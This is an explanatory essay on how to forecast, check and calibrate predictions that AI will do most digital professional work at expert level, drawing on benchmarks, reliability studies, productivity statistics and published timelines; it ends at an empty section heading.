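# Forecasting when AI will do most digital work at human expert level: how to make, check and calibrate the prediction

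## What is being forecast, and the argument for it

Many people who build or study AI predict that, within a few years, AI systems will do most of what people now do at a computer better than a typical professional. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, made an unusually specific prediction in February 2026, when he told the Financial Times that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he expected AI to fully automate most of the desk work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. Eighteen months from 13 February, when Fortune (2026) reported the interview, is August 2027. By June 2026 he had walked the prediction back, according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will be able to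 do anything purely digital by the end of 2027, as Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) reports.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises a test task in which a prospective client asks an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer for a quote. The manager opens the price spreadsheet, looks up the World Health Organization standards that the order has to meet, works out the figures and sends back an Excel file. If Suleyman's prediction came true, in 2027 the manager would forward the request to an AI system and get back a quote that the firm could send without changes. AI would also do most of the manager's other computer work, and most of the accountant's. Their remaining work would be deciding what to ask for, checking the results and dealing with people.

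The forecast is that on most work done at a computer, the AI's output will on average be better than what a typical professional would have produced. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than "fully automate", which implies that nobody has to touch the result. An AI could meet this standard and still occasionally turn in a bad quote, as human account managers do.

### The terms

Digital work is paid work whose inputs and outputs can all pass through a computer. This includes preparing the quote but not installing the equipment in a hospital. Few occupations are entirely digital, so lists of "digital occupations" need some care. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label each task listed for an occupation in the US Department of Labor's occupational database. It counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance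 and frequency, were digital. Registered nurses and pharmacists both meet that threshold, but a forecast about digital work covers a nurse's care plans and leaves out much of the rest of the shift.

A task is one piece of work with a deliverable, a product that somebody can judge. A job is a changing set of tasks plus responsibility for them. Preparing the quote is one task in the account manager's job, which also includes knowing when to turn a client away and taking the call when the price proves wrong.

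The bundle of tasks in a job changes when some of them become easy. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an example from the group's podcast. If an AI came to write better interview questions in advance than the staff do, the hard part would become asking follow-up questions during the recording. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects something similar on a large scale, with new and more demanding tasks appearing as AI takes over the present ones. He could be right about jobs even if Suleyman's forecast about tasks is correct.

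An agent is an AI model that works in steps, with tools such as a browser, files and code, until it delivers a result. The Epoch AI writer asked two agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, which is part of a two-hour publishing routine. Claude, using a browser extension, got bogged down in copying and pasting. ChatGPT's Atlas browser copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

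A model's scaffold is the software, tools, time and budget it is given when it works as an agent, and the scaffold can determine the outcome. Brand and Burnham describe a test of design and multimedia work in which the agents' computers ran Linux. Photoshop does not run on Linux, so the models had to use a less capable program. A poor result in such a test is partly due to the scaffold, and a forecaster who attributes it to the model alone will be too pessimistic.

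Context is the information about the client, organisation, history and purpose that a task needs beyond its written instructions. For the medical-equipment quote, it might matter that the client paid late last year, or that the firm would accept a thin margin to get a first sale in the client's region. Neither fact is likely to be in the price spreadsheet.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, used to compare models with each other or with human workers. GDPval, the source of the quote example, is a benchmark from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on the kind of work they do. Its main score comes from blind comparisons, in which an expert in the occupation sees the request, the reference files and unlabelled deliverables, some by a human and some by an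 AI, and ranks the deliverables, with ties allowed.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten occurs. The Epoch AI writer put such numbers on three tasks from the group's own work, for success by the end of 2026:

- 10% for rebuilding an interactive web version of a complex economic model
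- 5% for writing a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments
- 10% for the publishing chore

If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that the AI fails at all of them is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%. Three failures would therefore be the most likely result, and we would learn very little from it about how good the forecaster is. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, which is one reason to make small ones rather than a single large one about "most digital work".

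### The argument

The case for the prediction has five premises and a conclusion.

*(1) AI already matches professionals on many self-contained tasks.* A task is self-contained when the request and its attached files contain everything the worker needs. When OpenAI released GDPval, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human professional's on just under half of the tasks they compared, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The GDPval tasks, which include producing legal briefs and engineering blueprints, take a professional about seven hours on average.

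Brand and Burnham object that such well-defined tasks are only part of any profession, so even a very high score would show that AI can complete assignments but not that it can do the whole job.

*(2) Measured performance is rising fast.* By February 2026, less than five months after the release, the top GDPval score stood at 74%, again counting ties. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US economy. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept an AI's response without edits. Newer models beat older ones by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks, and the gains were similar in most families of jobs. Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide, in contrast to a wave that crashes over one narrow group of tasks at a time. Such broad gains support the argument because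 they make it more plausible that AI is also improving at tasks nobody has tested.

The trend may not last. It is estimated from a few years of data and depends on growth in computing power, which could slow. Mertens and colleagues treat their extrapolation to 2030 as an upper bound.

*(3) Typical human work is itself uneven, so the bar is below perfection.* An AI's quote should be compared with the one the firm would otherwise have sent, written by whoever was free. Mertens and colleagues build this into their scale, which has separate marks for work that is just usable as delivered, work as good as an average worker's, and work that is better. GDPval sets a higher human standard because its professionals needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition and promotion. A typical worker would presumably be easier to match.

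Experts also don't fully agree about what good work is. When two GDPval experts judged the same deliverables, they agreed 71% of the time. This figure is evidence more about judges than about workers, so it supports the premise less directly than it may seem to. Still, no deliverable, from a human or a machine, can be expected to satisfy everybody.

An average does not show how errors are distributed. An employer might reasonably prefer a person who often makes small, familiar mistakes to a system whose work is usually excellent but occasionally includes made-up citations.

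*(4) AI is cheap and quick enough to retry and check its work.* OpenAI estimates that the models are roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts on GDPval tasks. This counts only the model's running time and the price of using it, not the people who supervise the work and fit it into the business. At such prices a firm can afford several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and somebody can recognise a good result, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

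Models also do better work when they check it. Patwardhan and colleagues told a model to convert its finished documents into images and look at them before handing them over. The share of runs in which it did this rose from 15% to 97%, and experts preferred its deliverables more often than before. The effect can be very large when a computer can do the checking. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes AIs finishing projects that would take people months or years, with only a moderately sophisticated scaffold.

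All of this depends on telling good results from bad ones quickly, but in GDPval each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average.

*(5) Missing context can be supplied.* Patwardhan and colleagues found that the models did worse when the request held less context, and OpenAI reports gains from giving them more. A defender of the argument would say that if an AI's quote is wrong because it lacked information about the late payments, the fault is in its input, and the firm can fix that by connecting it to the accounts and correspondence. The Epoch AI writer found that Claude's attempt at an article suffered partly because it lacked information on the writer's preferences, and wondered whether supplying them could really be so hard.

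Much of what a worker knows was never written down. Mertens and colleagues point out that even when the information exists, supplying it may be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation.

*(6) So AI output will, in expectation, exceed typical human output on most digital tasks within a few years.* "In expectation" means on average, weighting each possible result by its probability. Premises 1 and 2 support the claim that AI will match and then surpass professionals on tasks that resemble the tests. Premise 3 reduces how far AI has to improve, and premise 4 adds to what a single attempt achieves. Without either of them, the conclusion might still come true, but later. The conclusion depends more heavily on premise 5. If that premise is false, the conclusion holds only for tasks that arrive with everything the worker needs, and it is far from clear that most tasks do.

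The conclusion is about the quality of output, not employment. A firm whose AI writes better quotes than its account managers do may want fewer managers, or it may send three times as many quotes and need people to handle the replies.

People who predict that AI will do "most digital tasks" outside their own field tend to count only the tasks they can see. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) finds "an underappreciation of what other people’s jobs entail" in such predictions.

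### The order of work

Someone who has to put a number on the conclusion does best to take the questions in a fixed order.

1. Write the claim down with a date, a human standard and a way of judging the outcome. "Most tasks" and "better" can otherwise stretch to fit whatever happens.
2. Look at earlier forecasts of the same kind and at how they turned out. This gives a starting probability before an impressive test result has had the chance to set one.
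3. Read the tests of present performance, with attention to who judged the work and what scaffold the AI had.
4. Extend the trend to the date in the claim.
5. Correct the result for context. The figure from step 4 applies to tasks that come with all their information attached, and real ones often don't.
6. Correct it again for the type of task. A program that a computer can test and an article that has to please an editor are unlikely to improve at the same speed.
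7. Decide how to treat failures that people blame on the user. When an AI does badly, somebody will often reply that the person asked it in the wrong way or chose the wrong settings. Sometimes that is true. The forecaster needs a rule for accepting or rejecting the reply, and needs it before seeing the cases.
8. Set a probability, and revise it as results come in. The old figures should stay on file, because without them nobody can check the forecaster's calibration later.

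## Stating the forecast so that it can be checked

When the 18 months in Mustafa Suleyman's prediction run out in August 2027, people could look at the same data and still disagree about whether he was right. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, across all models and tasks, the AI's work was at least usable as delivered in 60% of cases, at least as good as an average worker's in 49.7%, and better than an average worker's in 27%. Readers can conclude that AI already did most of these tasks or about a quarter of them, depending on whether they require work that is usable or work that is better than an average worker's.

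To avoid this argument, the forecaster has to settle in advance which work counts, how "most" is measured, which people the AI has to match, who judges, how much money and effort may go into the AI's attempt, and the date. Several of these choices can shift the forecast by years.

### Which work counts, and what "most" measures

Digital work includes negotiating a price on a video call, but people who predict that AI will take over digital work may be thinking only of documents, spreadsheets and code. Tests also tend to cover this narrower range. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which a language model seemed likely to cut a worker's time by at least 10%, and they put everything the model needed into the prompt. This excluded work that requires opening files, navigating software or going back and forth with colleagues. A claim about all digital work would probably come true later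 than a claim about the tasks in their survey.

A forecast that AI will do "most" digital work needs to specify a unit, such as tasks or hours. If an accountant's week contains eight half-hour tasks and two eight-hour tasks, an AI that does all the short tasks well but neither of the long ones has done 80% of the tasks but only 20% of the work measured in hours.

How much this matters depends on how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. In Mertens and colleagues' data, an AI that succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length succeeds at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. They also reanalysed results on software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. There the decline was four times as steep, measured in the logarithm of the odds, so a tenfold increase in length would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%. Counting hours would therefore delay the date a little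 for general office writing and a lot for software.

Weighting by wages would also delay it somewhat, because a lawyer's hour would count for more than a clerk's, and the survey's success rate was lower for legal tasks (49.8%) than for office and administrative support (63.9%). The forecast is hardest to meet if it counts whole jobs. If a job consists of ten tasks and the AI has an independent 90% chance of being good enough at each, the chance that it is good enough at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

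Hours seem the best unit for a forecast about work, because splitting one task into three changes the number of tasks but not the number of hours.

### Which people the AI has to match

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions and tools as the AI. This standard suits a study of general mental abilities, but it would be far too easy for paid work, because most adults can't prepare a set of company accounts.

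*TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, has a human baseline near the demanding extreme. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, from places such as Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human score.

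The better of two experts' attempts is a much harder standard to meet than a single attempt. An AI that does a task better than half of all experts would beat the better of two randomly chosen experts only a quarter of the time. To have an even chance, it would have to be better than about 71% of experts, since 0.71² is about 0.5. A forecast about "a typical professional" needs a standard between these, namely the work of one randomly chosen person who does such tasks for a living and has the usual amount of time.

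The forecaster also has to decide whether the human expert in the comparison may use AI. TasteVal did not let its experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. By 2029 a typical accountant may well use AI for much of the day. If the standard is an accountant using AI, it rises every time the models improve, and AI working alone might stay below it for a long time. The standard of an accountant working without AI stays fixed and seems closer to what people mean by the prediction, although such accountants may become hard to find.

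Published claims of "human-level" performance often lack these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images. Only 49 gave a human baseline (people's score on the same test), and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part and how their test differed from the AI's. Any report of a human baseline could reasonably be expected to include this information.

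### Who judges, and how much the AI may spend

Epoch AI tested AI models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. The same work therefore scores 65% with partial credit but zero when graded on whether Epoch would accept it as submitted. Acceptance is the better test of a claim about replacing a professional's output.

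AI could also do the judging, which is cheaper than using experts. *K-Bench* (2026) used three AI models to mark the results of 178 real requests to a scientific AI service. No human marked any of the runs, so nobody knows how a scientist would have marked them, or how well a scientist would have done on the same tasks.

The time and money allowed for a task can change whether the AI or the human does better. K-Bench cites RE-Bench, a 2024 test in which AI agents outscored human experts when the time limit was two hours but scored lower when it was eight, because the humans made better use of the extra time. A forecast should therefore give the human the time the job normally allows. It should also limit the cost of the AI's attempt, because otherwise someone could meet the standard by spending $5,000 on computing for a $300 task.

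Besides money, an attempt involves elicitation, which is the effort put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out the best a model can do. A specialist who spends a month preparing an agent for insurance claims will usually get better results than a claims handler who types in a request. A forecast that allows the month of preparation should come true earlier, but it is a poorer guide to what an ordinary office can expect.

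### How often the AI must succeed, and by when

A forecast that AI will do a task "reliably" means something very different if the forecaster has 90% success in mind rather than 99%. In Mertens and colleagues' survey, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success therefore rose from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1, or roughly 42% a year. If the odds kept growing at that pace, going from 80% success (4:1) to 90% (9:1) would take a little over two years, and going from 90% to 99% (99:1) would take nearly seven more.

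Differences between human standards can also be expressed in years. For 2030, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% for usable work, 85–96% for work as good as an average worker's, and 78–91% for work better than that. At the pace above, success rates for better work trail those for usable work by two or three years. Mertens and colleagues project near-perfect results at the average-worker standard in about 2035. These dates are optimistic, like the rest of their extrapolation.

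The forecaster should give the deadline as an exact day, because "by 2030" could mean the first day of the year or the last. The forecaster should also state whether a model counts when a laboratory has it or only when customers can buy it, and how long after the deadline test results may appear and still count.

### What "in expectation" means

"Better" can mean that the AI's work wins most comparisons, or that its average value is higher. These can point in opposite directions.

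Suppose an AI's output on some task is worth $110 to the firm in 97% of cases and costs it $1,500 in the other 3%, perhaps because a client acts on a wrong figure. A person's output is worth $100 in 99.5% of cases and costs $1,500 in 0.5%. In a side-by-side comparison, the AI's work is better about 97% of the time. But its expected value is 0.97 × $110 − 0.03 × $1,500 = $61.70, which is lower than the person's, 0.995 × $100 − 0.005 × $1,500 = $92.

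Suppose the firm adds a reviewer who costs $10 per task and catches 90% of the AI's errors. When the reviewer catches an error, the firm throws the work away, so it gets no value from that work but avoids the $1,500 cost.

| | Value of good work | Cost of errors that get through | Cost of review | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $99.50 | $7.50 | – | $92.00 |
| AI | $106.70 | $45.00 | – | $61.70 |
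| AI with review | $106.70 | $4.50 | $10.00 | $92.20 |
| Person with review | $99.50 | $0.75 | $10.00 | $88.75 |

The reviewed AI is ahead of the person by 20 cents. If the reviewer caught 80% of the errors instead of 90%, the AI would be behind again, at $87.70. Reviewing the person's work isn't worth the money because there are so few errors to catch.

Without a reviewer, the AI would have to cut its rate of costly errors from 3% to about 1.1% to break even. With error rates unchanged, it would come out ahead if a mistake cost less than $288. So even with the same win rate on both tasks, the AI could be the better choice for first drafts of internal memos and the worse one for tax returns.

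Small tests are likely to miss this problem. If the AI makes a costly error in 3% of tasks, it has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of making none in 20 tasks, and the tester would then see it win every time. To be 95% confident that the rate of costly errors is below 1.1%, a tester would need to see about 270 tasks in a row without one.

The example leaves out the cost of producing the work. If the person costs $50 per task and the AI 50 cents, the firm keeps $42 from the person's work and $61.20 from the AI's, even without review. The firm might then sensibly buy the AI's work even though it is worse. The forecast here is about whether AI does the work better, which is a separate question from whether it is the better deal.

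### Reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an average success rate hides most of what an employer needs to know about an agent. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures are dangerous, and break reliability down into four properties:

- consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task
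- robustness: it still works when a tool fails, a date format changes, or the customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"
- predictability: its stated confidence matches its results
- safety: it rarely breaks the rules it works under, and does little harm when it does

Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate isn't enough. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the final score is the average consistency over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. An employer can give the first agent its 80 tasks and keep the rest for people, but somebody has to check everything the second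 agent does.

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. The worked example treats the 3% of costly errors the same way. They leave this score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the rest of the time would otherwise look fine.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One has general research and file-handling tasks, and the other has the agent serve simulated airline customers. Each model attempted every task five times, and was also tested with reworded instructions and with tools that were made to fail. Over those two years accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability rose only a little, and barely at all on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The newest models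 broke the rules less often, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The agents improved more at matching their confidence to their overall success rates, but on the general tasks they got no better at telling which particular attempts had failed. Spotting failures could be worth a lot of money. Suppose the AI in the worked example flagged a fifth of its work as doubtful, and that fifth contained all its errors. The firm would need to review only the flagged work, at an average cost of $2 per task, and the AI's expected value would rise to $100.20.

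The evidence from Rabanser and colleagues is narrow. They used two benchmarks, with a single scaffold for each, and only 26 of the airline tasks because others contained mistakes. Reliability will follow from ability, since an agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would have a consistency of 0.96, but the forecasts are about the years before agents reach that level. Until then, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unfit to work unattended. A forecast therefore needs to specify whether a person checks the AI's work before it reaches the client.

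### Ability and use

An ability forecast is about what AI could do if somebody set it up properly, and a use forecast is about what work it will actually do. Elon Musk's prediction is an ability forecast. Suleyman made both kinds in one interview when he predicted "human-level performance" (ability) and full automation of desk work (use).

If AI were rapidly taking over digital work, output per hour should rise quickly in official figures. Suppose digital work makes up a third of all working hours and, within two years, AI comes to do half of that work, with total output unchanged. Working hours would fall by a sixth, and output per hour would rise by 20%, or about 9.5% a year.

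The latest American figures are good but far below that. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are noisy, and the Bureau's first estimate for this one was 3.6%. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

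It isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the faster growth mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on productivity so far looks small. Most of its analysis dates from June, before the third-quarter figures. EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* agrees about the timing but says AI may be contributing now. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a Substack post by aleximas from March 2026, goes further and interprets a large upward revision of the data as a sign of gains from AI.

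Broader measures give similar results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators that should rise if AI is transforming the American economy. On 1 July 2026 it classed six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and found none decisive. The neutral indicators included output growth and productivity growth.

The two indicators rated "strong" are the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before ChatGPT. The Lab's method compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so it counts the continuation of an earlier trend as evidence of transformation. The two ratings are therefore weaker evidence about AI than the word "strong" suggests.

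The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 firms to compare employment across occupations by their exposure to AI. Since November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. Economists disagree about the cause, and one of the studies the Lab reviews attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

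Many firms have AI tools but don't rely on them much. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains.

Some of the delay comes from factors that tests of ability don't measure, such as the need to review AI's work and liability for its mistakes. In a study of more than 80,000 people by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking its work. A tribunal in British Columbia confirmed in 2024 that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell customers, so a firm that replaces an employee with an agent still pays for the agent's mistakes.

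Firms also have to pay to connect the AI to their systems and change who does what, and Mertens and colleagues expect this cost to hold back small firms in particular. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds reasons for keeping people even where AI can do the tasks. For example, some customers want to deal with a human, and some institutions need a human to be accountable.

Hong and colleagues instead attribute the weak economic data to AI not being good enough yet. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest. In their one example of a model that does pass, Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch is a small organisation of AI researchers, which is about the easiest place to make such a change, so adoption would probably take longer at a hospital or a bank.

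Poor productivity figures are a reason to lower the ability forecast if AI falls short on real work, but they are weak evidence about ability if AI can do the work and firms are slow to adopt it. The evidence so far fits a mixture of both explanations, so a forecaster should respond to the figures by lowering the ability forecast a little and the use forecast a lot.

### A model question

The question below is an ability forecast. It requires 300 tasks of each kind because smaller samples would miss rare, serious errors. Such a test would be expensive. With 20 kinds of work and about seven hours per task, as in GDPval, the human work alone would take 42,000 hours, or about 21 years of full-time work for one person. Perhaps nobody will pay for it, so the question also needs a fallback.

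> On 31 December 2029, will AI agents produce more valuable work on average than typical professionals do, in kinds of work that make up more than half of the hours of digital work in the United States? Digital work means paid tasks, other than live conversation, that end in a deliverable and whose inputs and outputs can all pass through a computer. The testers divide this work into 20 kinds, weight each by the hours that American workers spent on it in 2025, and draw 300 real tasks of each kind at random from firms' records. One person does each task alone, for the usual pay and in the usual time, without generative AI. The testers choose this person at random from people with two to ten years' experience who do such tasks for a living. Any AI agent that the public can buy on 31 December 2029 is eligible, and specialists may spend up to a month preparing it for each kind of work without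 seeing the test tasks. The agent gets the same files, accounts and background information as the person, and an attempt may cost up to half of the person's pay for the task. Nobody reviews or edits its result before judging. A specialist first checks the figures and references in each deliverable. Three people who buy or supervise such work, and who do not know who or what produced the deliverable, then estimate its value to the client in dollars, and the middle estimate counts. They subtract the likely cost of any errors, so the value can be negative. The answer is yes if the AI's work is worth more on average than the professionals' in kinds of work that together make up more than 50% of the hours. If nobody has published such a test by 31 December 2030, three referees named in advance decide from the closest tests available and publish their reasons.

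## Starting from existing forecasts and their record

Nobody has published a probability for the model question, but many people have predicted dates for similar milestones. Those dates are a sensible place to start, once we know what each forecaster meant and how well earlier forecasts turned out.

### Who predicts what

Company executives tend to give the earliest dates. Suleyman based his date on the exponential growth of computing power, according to Allwork.Space's *Microsoft AI Chief Predicts All White-Collar Work Will Be Done By AI* (2026). In June he said he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not to replace their roles altogether, Mousicos reports. That weakens his claim about jobs but leaves open whether AI will perform the tasks at a human level.

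Musk's forecast dates have moved later. He predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of prominent predictions, lists that forecast as a miss. In January 2026 he said that AI at or above human intelligence could arrive that year. He has since given the end of 2027 as the date for anything purely digital.

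Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects "powerful AI" by about early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that he means a system more skilled than the most capable humans that can work alone for days or weeks at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is far more than the model question requires. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, has made predictions that are easier to check. According to a video summary on Learning Library, he expected AI to work full eight-hour days by mid-2026, match human experts by the end of that year and surpass them by 2027. Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, said in 2025 that human intellectual work would lose its economic value in roughly 1,000 days.

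Outside the companies, opinion is more divided. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said early in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by how fast AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because laboratories care whether a training recipe works and don't need a theory of why. AI would therefore automate AI research, which would compress many years of progress into one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still thinks that AI's inability to learn on the job limits it at work today.

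Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the last step of that argument. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he says there isn't enough evidence that AI could keep speeding up its own development without matching growth in computing power. He puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

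Waiting three years may not settle their disagreement. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 55% and Erdil's is 15%. If no such speed-up happens, Erdil will have given that outcome an 85% chance and Kokotajlo 45%, so the evidence will favour Erdil by less than two to one. If it does happen, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo by almost four to one.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine the pace of change. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They give no date, but they plan to repeat the tests regularly, which will show whether the gap is closing.

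| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostaque | 2025 | Human intellectual work loses its economic value within about 1,000 days | In 2028, if somebody defines "value" |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI more skilled than the most capable humans by about early 2027 | In 2027 |
| Schrittwieser | 2025 | AI works eight-hour days by mid-2026, matches experts by the end of 2026, surpasses them by the end of 2027 | Partly; the answer depends on the success rate and the test |
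| Musk | 2026 | AI at or above human intelligence possibly in 2026; AI can do anything purely digital by the end of 2027 | At the end of each year |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks, and full automation of most desk work, within 12 to 18 months | In August 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equals the best experts in every field by 2030 | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than 50% chance of AI that outdoes every human expert before 2029 | In 2029, as one of many forecasts |
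| Erdil | November 2026 | Median of 2040 for full automation | Not for years |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | November 2026 | Abilities improve quickly; institutions change more slowly | No, because there is no date |

Some forecasts about other AI capabilities can be checked sooner. The researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027. A forecaster who makes several such predictions will have a track record long before 2040.

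### What groups of forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covered 339 experts, whose median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. This forecast is about how much people use AI, so it could come true through simple tasks such as tidying up emails.

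In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined strictly as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

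Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. The overall chance is therefore about 20% (0.8 × 0.25) by 2039 and about 40% by 2050. It would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

The model question is much easier to satisfy. It compares AI with a randomly chosen professional rather than one in the top tenth, and requires AI to win in only half the hours of digital work. An expert could, without contradiction, expect AGI in 2050 and a "yes" to the model question in 2029.

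FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) uses a closer definition, under which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It tracks predictions from well-known forecasters and the community on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and update predictions. Some of these predictions fit the definition only loosely. Most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but during 2025 several of them, and the Metaculus community, moved their dates later. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

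The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved later and then earlier. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's methods but barely changed its dates.

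Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

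It is healthy for a forecast to move in both directions over time. A run of changes in one direction is more suspicious, because a forecaster who is at 50% today and expects to be at 60% next month should already be at 60%. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about the November revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks many people should have changed their forecasts earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing information about their internal pace for months.

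### How wording moves the date by decades

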